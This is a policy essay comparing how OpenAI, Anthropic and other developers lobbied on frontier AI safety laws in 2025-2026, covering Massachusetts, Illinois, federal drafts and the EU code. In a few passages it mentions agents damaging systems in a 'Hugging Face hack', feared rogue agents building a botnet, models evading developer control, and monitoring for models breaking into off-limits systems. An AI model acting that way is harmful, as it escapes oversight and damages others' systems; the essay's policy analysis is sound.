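Senator Barry Finegold had been trying to pass a frontier AI law in Massachusetts since 2025. His earlier bill, *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025), went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee in October 2025. In July 2026, senators instead put AI rules into a $575.4 million economic development package and passed it on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

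Press reports differ on how often outsiders would have to assess the models. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* said every four months, while other accounts said every six. The bill contains both intervals, for different duties. Amendment 471, which the Massachusetts Senate (2026) published on July 23, added recurring risk reports, audits and outside evaluations, none of which were in the Ways and Means draft. The amendment requires a large developer to publish its own risk report at least every 180 days (about six months) and to have an independent evaluator assess its models at least every 120 days (about four months).

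| | Illinois law | Massachusetts Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assessment | Summary with each new model | Also an overall risk report at least every 180 days |
| Audit of compliance | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2027 |
| Outside evaluation of the models' dangers | Not required | At least every 120 days, from 2027 |
| Who publishes the outsiders' findings | The developer, with redactions | The developer publishes the audit, the evaluator its own evaluation, both with redactions |

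Under the Massachusetts schedules, a developer can need fewer evaluations if it publishes risk reports more often. It must also engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each report. If it publishes reports 180 days apart, it needs an extra evaluation between each pair, or about four a year. If it publishes every 120 days, one evaluation can follow each report, so three a year are enough.

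The evaluators would have a much wider task than the Illinois auditors. They would judge how much risk the models pose in each category of catastrophe, how far the models can automate AI research, and whether the developer's own report is complete and rigorous. They would have access to the developer's most capable models and could publicly disagree with its conclusions. The risk reports would also have to cover any model a company used internally that was materially more capable than its released ones.

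A developer would normally choose and pay its evaluator, which could discourage harsh findings. To limit this, the amendment requires evaluators to disclose their funding and any other work they do for the developer, and lets the attorney general rate them. It also requires the attorney general to look into licensing evaluators and to arrange public or pooled funding, if the legislature provides money.

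### OpenAI's objections

Fernandez called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project also supported it. OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In letters to lawmakers in August, OpenAI's policy executives asked Massachusetts to consider a requirement like Illinois's, with annual audits, and warned that "fragmented oversight" would be an "unhappy result".

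Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". Yet the Massachusetts text is consistent with the Illinois law. It repeats the Illinois audit clause almost word for word, so one yearly audit could probably satisfy most of both. The evaluations are an additional duty that a developer could perform without breaking any Illinois rule. In August, only Illinois required audits, so there was also no uniform standard for Massachusetts to disturb.

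OpenAI also argued that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators feared. But the amendment doesn't make a release wait for an evaluation, and Ryan noted that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development. Evaluations could still delay releases indirectly by occupying the safety staff who also prepare them. That concern is reasonable, but it is a much weaker objection than a legal barrier to releasing defensive tools would be.

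Fowler compared the Illinois audits to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He meant to criticize the Massachusetts evaluations, but his comparison also implies that the Illinois audits don't examine the most dangerous part of the machine.

Google's opposition is consistent with its June plan for federal oversight, which would have kept audit reports confidential. In Massachusetts, evaluators would publish their findings several times a year.

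### The bill in conference

Massachusetts had not decided by early December. The House passed its own version of the package 148 to 2 on July 8, without any frontier AI provisions, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. On July 30, each chamber appointed three negotiators to agree on a single text. Finegold is one of them. The package dies unless both chambers pass a final version by January 5, 2027, when the session ends.

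The AI provisions could fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. They are in the same package as a disputed change to the state's tax rebate law. Aaron Michlewitz, the House's chief budget negotiator, also said in December that legislators might not finish all twelve bills then in conference. Governor Maura Healey, who was trying to attract AI companies to the state, had not included the safeguards in her original proposal.

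Finegold kept promoting them in the meantime, including at an Axios event in October where Anthropic's logo was on the backdrop. He said there that AI should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*).

### Two routes to a national standard

Lehane calls OpenAI's new approach to the states "reverse federalism", in which states pass nearly identical laws one after another until the shared rules become a national standard in practice or give Congress one to adopt. In April, an OpenAI spokesperson had already told Munis that the company hoped state laws would "inform a national framework". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concluded that the laws in California, New York and Illinois had effectively created a national compliance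 standard.

The approach differed sharply from 2025, when OpenAI asked for federal protection from state laws. It also led the company to accept some liability. Adam's Law makes chatbot companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including self-harm and emotional manipulation. OpenAI helped negotiate the law, and Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, said it would "set the standard for AI youth safety". Five months earlier, the company had supported a shield against liability for mass deaths. OpenAI already faced lawsuits and may have valued a clear statement of what counted as reasonable care.

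Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts reverse federalism with the super PAC money from OpenAI's president, which supports a federal law to override the states. Stan argues that the two are compatible if OpenAI wants to help write the rules wherever legislators make them. That is plausible, but nearly every company, including Anthropic, wants to help write its own rules, so this motive does not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic want different ones.

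Anthropic has endorsed a stronger law in each new state: disclosure in California in 2025, audits in Illinois in May 2026, and repeated evaluations in Massachusetts two months later. This approach could raise the national standard even if no other state followed, because evaluators would test the same models that people use everywhere. For the same reason, legislators in one state could impose costs on developers across the country, which is a fair objection whatever OpenAI's motives for preferring uniform rules.

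Both strategies affect what Congress can later offer. California, New York and Illinois all allow developers to satisfy some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In Illinois, the federal standards must include comparable audits. Hashim argued in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that audits became the minimum for any federal deal once SB 315 passed, and that each further state law would strengthen safety advocates in federal negotiations. If so, OpenAI made a weak federal replacement harder to obtain by endorsing SB 315, and a company that cared only about escaping state rules would have had good reason not to endorse it.

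OpenAI and Anthropic each asked states to make competitors do something it had already decided to do itself. In the same month that OpenAI objected to the Massachusetts evaluations, it asked California to toughen SB 53 with duties it had largely taken on already. Anthropic's preferences likewise resembled its existing practice. In February 2026 it had revised its safety policy to promise a risk report every three to six months, much like the reports Massachusetts would require every 180 days.

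### Which company would bear the larger burden

How often a company releases models would make little difference, because the 120 days run by the calendar. A company that releases a model every month needs no more evaluations than one that releases a single model a year. Anthropic and OpenAI also release at a similar pace. In 2025, Anthropic released new Claude models in six different months, and OpenAI released new general-purpose models in at least six. At that rate, each company would release new models in about two of the four months in a typical 120-day period. A rule that required an evaluation before every release would probably have been harder on both.

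A company that offered more models would still give its evaluators more to examine each time and have more to explain in its risk reports, but the cost would be small for any of the large developers. If the evaluations, reports and staff time came to $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay the largest share of its revenue, about 0.06% at its pace in the first half of 2026. OpenAI would pay about 0.04% of its annualized revenue in November, and Google's parent, Alphabet, would pay about 0.005%.

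OpenAI might have more new work to do than Anthropic, which had already promised regular risk reports. It might also have more to lose from what the evaluators published so soon after the Hugging Face hack. Bad findings could send its business customers to Anthropic, even though the evaluations themselves would hardly change what either company charged. But Anthropic would face the same scrutiny. If Anthropic mainly wanted to hurt OpenAI, it would have done better to insist on SB 3261's liability for harm to children, which would have cost Anthropic almost nothing.

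## The calls to slow down in September 2026 and the federal bills that followed

In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still arguing over whether Massachusetts should require outside evaluations of their models several times a year. By mid-September, their chief executives had publicly agreed that the whole industry should slow down. Both companies were also lobbying Congress at the time, so readers can compare their public statements with the legislation they wanted.

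### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

The agreement began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published on September 12. Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own more capable successors. He thought this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His other reason was the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody and did little damage in it, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

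He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

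Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. For the third step, Amodei thought the most feasible agreement was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and the hardest to get was a speed limit on self-improving AI.

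Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all endorsed the call within nine hours, but in separate posts and without a common text to sign. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had at least included a deadline and something to publish by then. Altman made the most specific promise in the replies, calling embedded evaluators a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would have them too.

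The executives were also calling for a fairly modest slowdown. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want to halt training. Altman said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A company could meet that standard and still move faster than it did the year before.

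Both companies had addressed the idea before. In June Anthropic had written that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that no single lab should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The summer's incidents then changed the politics, and days before the essay an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. The executives therefore spoke when silence would have been awkward, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence of what they believed.

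### Who would gain from slowing down

David Sacks, the White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, challenged the companies to slow down voluntarily or be seen as seeking capture again. He is partly right, since no law stops a developer from training its next model more slowly, and one that will slow down only if the government also restrains its competitors may have that restraint as its real aim. But a developer can sincerely think that slowing down alone is useless. If the danger comes from whichever company is least careful, a careful company that falls behind loses money without making anyone much safer.

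Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and that it was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that binds all developers equally tends to preserve their ranking, so the leader has the least to lose from it. Amodei made a related point, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but did not think the industry should be left to regulate itself.

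A company's place in the race does not predict the other responses well, however. Neither SpaceXAI nor Meta was ahead, and both could have used the time to catch up, but Musk endorsed the slowdown while Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated one. ABC News described some technology executives as bristling at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Zuckerberg's opposition fits Meta's record of resisting frontier safety rules and his more optimistic view of the technology. Musk had also called for a pause in 2023, when his new company was behind. His support for slowing down at two quite different stages of his company's growth is modest evidence of a settled belief, although he had competitors to catch both times.

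### The White House accord

On September 29, Zuckerberg joined President Trump and executives from five other companies in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The six companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*; Microsoft did not sign.

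The accord sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, including whether they break into off-limits systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

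On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53, which requires no audits. But Illinois had already made audits compulsory from 2028, so for companies covered by its law, the accord mostly brings forward audits they would soon have to undergo anyway. The accord lets each company choose its auditor and says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now it creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models.

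Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei told journalists the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for AI safety. Sacks was not a signatory. A joint statement this short can attract both people who want a law and people who hope to make one unnecessary. The White House commitments of 2023 were similar in that respect, but they were meant to last until regulation replaced them.

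Congress seemed content with the arrangement. Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the event, promised "steady hands" but did not promise legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted from the Senate

The most likely route to a federal law that autumn was a bipartisan negotiation in the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, had tied the 2025 moratorium to broadband money. Its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, made her concerns public on September 9, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

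OpenAI supported the bill more than any other developer did. Two days after Amodei's essay, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical because they thought the talks might let the industry police itself. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore disagreed over the only bill that had some chance of passing, although their chief executives had just agreed on slowing down.

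OpenAI's public position sounded stricter than that. Days before the essay appeared, Chris Lehane published a statement saying the company was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. His ideal federal framework included common testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules for reporting incidents and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, according to ABC News. He also said OpenAI would advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that held back its own models.

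This position was very different from Lehane's request in March 2025 for a voluntary federal program and protection from state laws. But only a month before the new statement, OpenAI had opposed independent evaluations in Massachusetts. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI objected only to a state setting the requirement. In that case, it should have pressed the Senate to write independent assessments into the federal bill. If it supported a bill without them, it was giving up the strictest part of its own list to get a single national rule.

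A less cynical reading of OpenAI's support is that the company may have expected Congress to pass only one AI bill that year and preferred a weak bill to none. Amodei had made much the same judgment about SB 53 in 2025, when Anthropic endorsed the bill after legislators had removed its audits. In September, the companies disagreed about whether a modest federal law would be a first step or would block stronger state laws. Anthropic thought it would block them. A month later, a leak showed what Anthropic had been asking for.

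### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic had begun promoting federal proposals called the Advanced AI Framework, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, about how slowly politics was responding to AI. He wanted AI models to be tested and audited as rigorously as cars, airplanes or drugs. He wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high safety standards (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

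On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the bill represented the framework's proposals. The bill's terms were much milder than the June essay suggested.

Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

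To take the model off the market, the department would then have to ask a federal court for an order. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

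The draft would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their laws on child safety and some other subjects, but their legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. The table compares these terms with what Anthropic's executives said in public.

| | Public position | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | Block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards (June) | A court may block a model if the government proves an imminent risk of mass harm |
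| Outside evaluators | Continuous access, like an employee's (September) | Periodic assessments by evaluators who certify themselves |
| State laws | Override them only in exchange for a very strong federal standard | Overrides state frontier laws and bars states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Pace of development | Limits on the rate of unchecked progress (September) | None |

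Amodei had warned that a group of rogue agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage in 6 to 12 months, which is hundreds of times the draft's financial threshold. But the draft also requires imminence, and a harm 6 to 12 months away is hardly imminent, so a judge could accept everything in his essay and still refuse to block the model.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July after revising their Great American AI Act. Both bills would override state frontier laws and require outside assessments. But the FRONTIER Act would license the assessors, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An evaluator with no license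 to lose has less reason to risk displeasing a customer. Payment alone is not the problem, since developers would also pay their auditors in Illinois and Massachusetts.

Nathan Calvin of Encode was "viscerally angry" about the draft. He argued that it would probably make it harder to get a court to restrict a frontier model, and he noted that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since the government would have to prove it to win. His first point is more serious, because a state court can act today under laws that the draft would have overridden.

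Hashim also objected that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws, any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. But he said the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, models escaping containment and AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a long post. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced Cimino's arguments and answered them one at a time in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put the framework into legal language because congressional offices had asked to see it that way. He said it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include.

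On preemption, Cimino repeated that Congress should override state safety laws only if it sets a very strong federal standard, and then only narrowly. He promised to make it clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. But he added that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill unless it constrained regulation somewhere. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, answered that the draft did not contain a very strong standard, so it did not meet Anthropic's own condition for preemption.

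Cimino defended the court's role by comparing it with urgent workplace safety cases, where judges can also act quickly. He thought the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use it. Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with a frontier model might be irreversible, so the government should be able to take the model down first and argue afterward. He also pointed out that, under the workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

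Cimino said that the risk thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. That is a fair account of their origin, but the California law, SB 53, uses them to define which risks a company must write about and assess. The draft would have used them to decide when the government could intervene, and a threshold that is reasonable for reporting might be much too high for intervention.

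Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic seemed more afraid that the government would enforce rules against it than that the government would be unable to enforce rules against anyone. Anthropic had reason to fear enforcement, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June and it was in a legal dispute with the Department of War. Distrust of the administration could explain why the draft gave courts the final word, and even why it denied the department power to license evaluators or set standards. It does not explain why Anthropic wanted to stop states from suspending a dangerous model, which would have made Anthropic and every other developer harder to restrain.

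The draft would also probably have overridden the Massachusetts evaluations that Anthropic had praised in the summer. Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, which opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a comprehensive law. The draft is the closest example in the record of these disputes of a private position weaker than the public one, which is what a concern for reputation predicts. A negotiating draft doesn't state everything a company wants. But negotiators who expect to make concessions usually start by asking for more than the other side will accept, and Anthropic started by asking for less than a bill already before Congress would have required.

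The draft's court test, self-certified evaluators and override of state laws would have protected all the large developers about equally, so the draft does not look like an attempt to hurt OpenAI.

Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In November its chief executive published a stronger outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed that a federal law include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace development. The last three go well beyond the leaked text. But the outline contains principles rather than bill text, and the October leak had shown that Anthropic's principles could be weakened considerably when drafted as a bill.

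### Congress after the midterms

The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027, which weakened the case for accepting a modest federal law quickly. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Democrats still cannot impose strict rules on their own, because Trump can veto a bill, and Republicans will need Democratic votes for any deal that would override state laws.

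By December, the plans in the House were to keep state laws stronger than the federal standard. Developers would still face Illinois's audits, for example, and whatever Massachusetts passes. OpenAI would get a national minimum but not the uniformity it has asked for since 2024. Anthropic would lose the protection from state action that its draft contained, although Cimino's reply suggested that the company could accept a larger role for the states.

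These plans will test the companies' arguments better than the moratorium did, because they would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. A developer that fears careless competitors should support that minimum, while one that mainly wants relief from state laws will have little reason to.

### Whether any developer has slowed down

No developer has shown that it has slowed the development of more capable models since September. The definitions that Amodei and Altman chose make such a claim hard to check, because outsiders cannot observe how fast a company would have developed models otherwise.

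OpenAI and Anthropic have shown some signs of caution. In August OpenAI said its new safeguards had been very costly and had delayed its research. Altman later announced that the company would postpone its public listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote in November that it had taken several other first steps toward his proposed rules. These measures may have slowed the companies' work. But embedded evaluators can slow a company only if it listens to them, and postponing a public listing delays shareholders' gains but not necessarily the company's models.

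Other conduct suggests the opposite. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI introduced products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent. Basu reported that the company was then seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. Anthropic carried on with its listing. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

A narrower case arose in early December, when The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments, and to leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, they said the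 weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

So the two companies can still act together when they face the same problem in the same week. The statement also committed them to more concrete measures than the September endorsements did. But it concerned how to handle results they already had, and restricting those results gives neither company's customers a reason to leave.

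### Antitrust law and distrust

Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The main obstacle is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by several developers to delay their next models could look like an agreement to restrict output. Good intentions are unlikely to excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

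Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that earlier in the year, before the September essay, senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill. Altman, however, said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before acting on safety.

He was right about much of this. Antitrust law does not stop a company from slowing down by itself, admitting evaluators or publishing its tests. Nor does it stop competitors from asking Congress for the same law. The Supreme Court settled that in 1961, in a case about railroads that had campaigned together for laws against truckers, the same rivalry Stigler later studied. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have sent Congress a joint bill to slow the whole industry. Antitrust law explains fairly well why there is no private agreement on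 pace, but not why the two companies backed different legislation.

Distrust explains more. Suppose a developer values a slowdown at 3 if its main competitor also slows down, loses 9 if it slows down alone, and would otherwise carry on at a value of 0. If p is the probability that the competitor keeps its promise, slowing down is worthwhile only when

3p − 9(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 75%. Even a developer that sincerely wants to slow down will not do so if it gives its competitor a two-in-three chance of keeping the promise. Embedded evaluators could raise p, and Amodei called them the key to verifying any commitment about pace. It is therefore significant that both companies accepted them, since a developer that planned to cheat would have good reason not to.

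But evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic cannot report on Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had openly rejected a coordinated slowdown. His stated position is enough reason to expect Meta to keep going. Chinese developers could also be expected to continue, since no agreement among American companies would bind them. A federal law could at least cover Meta, and it would need no antitrust exemption. In the autumn of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had proposed a bill to Congress that would require a slowdown.

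## What the cases share and where they differ

OpenAI and Anthropic ended up on different sides of six of the eight measures in the table below. They agreed only on the final RAISE Act in New York and on SB 315 in Illinois. The other developers' positions are harder to determine because they mostly left the public argument to trade groups. The table omits Microsoft, which has taken almost no positions under its own name. A dash means the company has no known position.

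| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | "Support if amended", then a favorable letter without an endorsement | Opposed | "Oppose unless amended" | Registered "concerns" and argued against it | Musk supported it |
| Federal moratorium, 2025 | Opposed | Supported preemption, did not quite endorse the moratorium | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it | – |
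| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed | Sought an exemption, then in 2026 asked California to toughen the law | Trade groups opposed it | A trade group sought changes; Meta praised the signed law | – |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Criticized the first version, supported the final one | Supported the final version | Trade groups opposed it | Trade groups opposed it | – |
| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Opposed | Supported, then disowned the liability shield | – | – | – |
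| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | A trade group opposed it | A trade group opposed it | – |
| Massachusetts package, 2026 | Supported | Opposed | Opposed | – | – |
| Senate negotiations, autumn 2026 | Skeptical, circulated its own draft | Supported | – | – | – |

### Which provisions divide the developers

None of the five now publicly opposes having to publish a safety plan. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed laws that require one, Google proposed a federal version in June 2026, and Meta praised SB 53 after the governor signed it. Yearly audits have also gained support. California legislators cut them from SB 53 in September 2025, but eight months later OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an Illinois bill that included them.

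This agreement is less impressive because it came late. The developers fought over compulsory plans in SB 1047 and mostly stopped once California required them. By August 2026, OpenAI was suggesting the Illinois audits to Massachusetts as the reasonable alternative to something stricter. A company gives up little by accepting a duty it already has in another state. In any given year, developers therefore divide mostly over provisions that no state has enacted yet, which in 2026 meant repeated evaluations by outsiders who publish their own findings.

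Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed most sharply over the liability shield in SB 3444, but neither has been consistent about liability. In 2024 Anthropic proposed that developers share liability when a poor safety plan contributes to a catastrophe, but it later endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, which lack that provision. OpenAI backed the shield in April 2026, but by September it had helped negotiate a California law that makes chatbot companies liable for some kinds of harm.

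The longest-running disagreement is about who should make the rules. OpenAI asked for federal regulation in 2024, for federal protection from state laws in 2025, and for nearly identical state laws in 2026. Anthropic has also always said it would prefer a national standard, but until October 2026 it supported state laws in the meantime. The draft bill it circulated to Congress would have overridden three laws it had supported. The two companies are therefore closer than their public quarrels suggest, and they now disagree mostly about what Congress should require in exchange for overriding state laws.

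### Whether positions follow the business

Whether a company has a large consumer business predicts its position better than anything else about its business. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all serve enormous numbers of consumers, resisted SB 1047 and wanted Congress to override state laws. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, did neither. xAI is the exception, since Grok is a consumer chatbot and Musk supported SB 1047. But having many users raises the cost of only some rules, such as those on liability and child protection, so it does not explain the split over Massachusetts, where an evaluation would cost about the same however many people used the model.

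Lawsuits follow the same pattern as consumer numbers, and the two are nearly impossible to separate. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides, and Google faces similar claims, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Meta has paid heavily to settle with state attorneys general. These three companies also have the most consumers.

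Anthropic's legal troubles in 2026 were mostly with the federal government, which among other things forced it to withdraw its Fable 5 model in June. Anthropic's draft bill would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a court before blocking a model. OpenAI, which had more trouble from families and state officials, spent 2025 asking for protection from state law. Each company sought protection from the authority that had hurt it, or seemed likely to. The pattern isn't perfect. The Future of Life Institute notes that similar federal restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, and OpenAI still supported the Senate negotiations.

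Whether a company releases open weights explains little about its position on safety laws, beyond Meta's complaints in 2024 about responsibility for modified copies of Llama. OpenAI became friendlier to regulation after releasing two open-weight models in August 2025, the opposite of what this theory predicts, although its main products stayed closed. Meta's objections should have softened as it grew more cautious about releasing weights. Its praise for SB 53 fits that prediction, but its election spending and Zuckerberg's opposition to a coordinated slowdown a year later do not.

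Company size explains the split even less well. Anthropic led the campaign for safety laws while it was much smaller than Google or Meta, and it kept endorsing stricter state laws as it grew. If large companies wanted rules that they could afford and small rivals could not, Google and Meta should have led the campaign.

With only five companies and several overlapping features, a pattern could easily be a coincidence. The evidence is stronger where a feature predicts an objection to a particular clause, as Meta's release of Llama did, than where it predicts general support or opposition.

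### When costs or politics change

Most of the changes in the table came after the political climate had shifted. OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the idea of licensing the most capable models, but two years later, under an administration that disliked regulation, he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, as the Future of Life Institute records. OpenAI moved back toward supporting regulation in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had made politicians more receptive to it. Google proposed mandatory audits in the same few months.

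Costs sometimes changed too. OpenAI had paid for much of the extra security it wanted California to require before it asked the state to toughen SB 53. But new evidence about risk, from Mythos and then the Hugging Face hack, came at about the same time as the changes in costs and politics. A company that had sincerely changed its mind would therefore have shifted its position at about the same time as one that was following public opinion.

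Positions that go against the prevailing politics are more informative but rare. Anthropic took two in 2025, when it opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53 despite a hostile White House. But in February 2026 it replaced its own binding commitments, including one about pausing development, with recommendations for the whole industry that it expressly did not promise to follow alone. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges.

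In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was asking legislators for stricter rules while loosening its own commitments. A company that thinks restraint is useless unless competitors share it would do both. So would a company that finds it easier to support bills than to keep its own promises. The two should act differently when a strict bill is about to pass.

That may happen soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January 2027 and have taken full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. A company that mainly follows the politics will probably endorse stricter bills in 2027 than it did in 2025, even if its costs and its view of the risks have not changed.

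### The European code of practice

In the American fights, the companies could hope to stop or rewrite a bill, but in Europe they faced a finished law. The European Union's AI Act imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2025. Three weeks earlier, the European Commission had published a voluntary code of practice that companies could follow to show they were complying. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to makers of the most advanced models.

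Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are among the signatories of the whole code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

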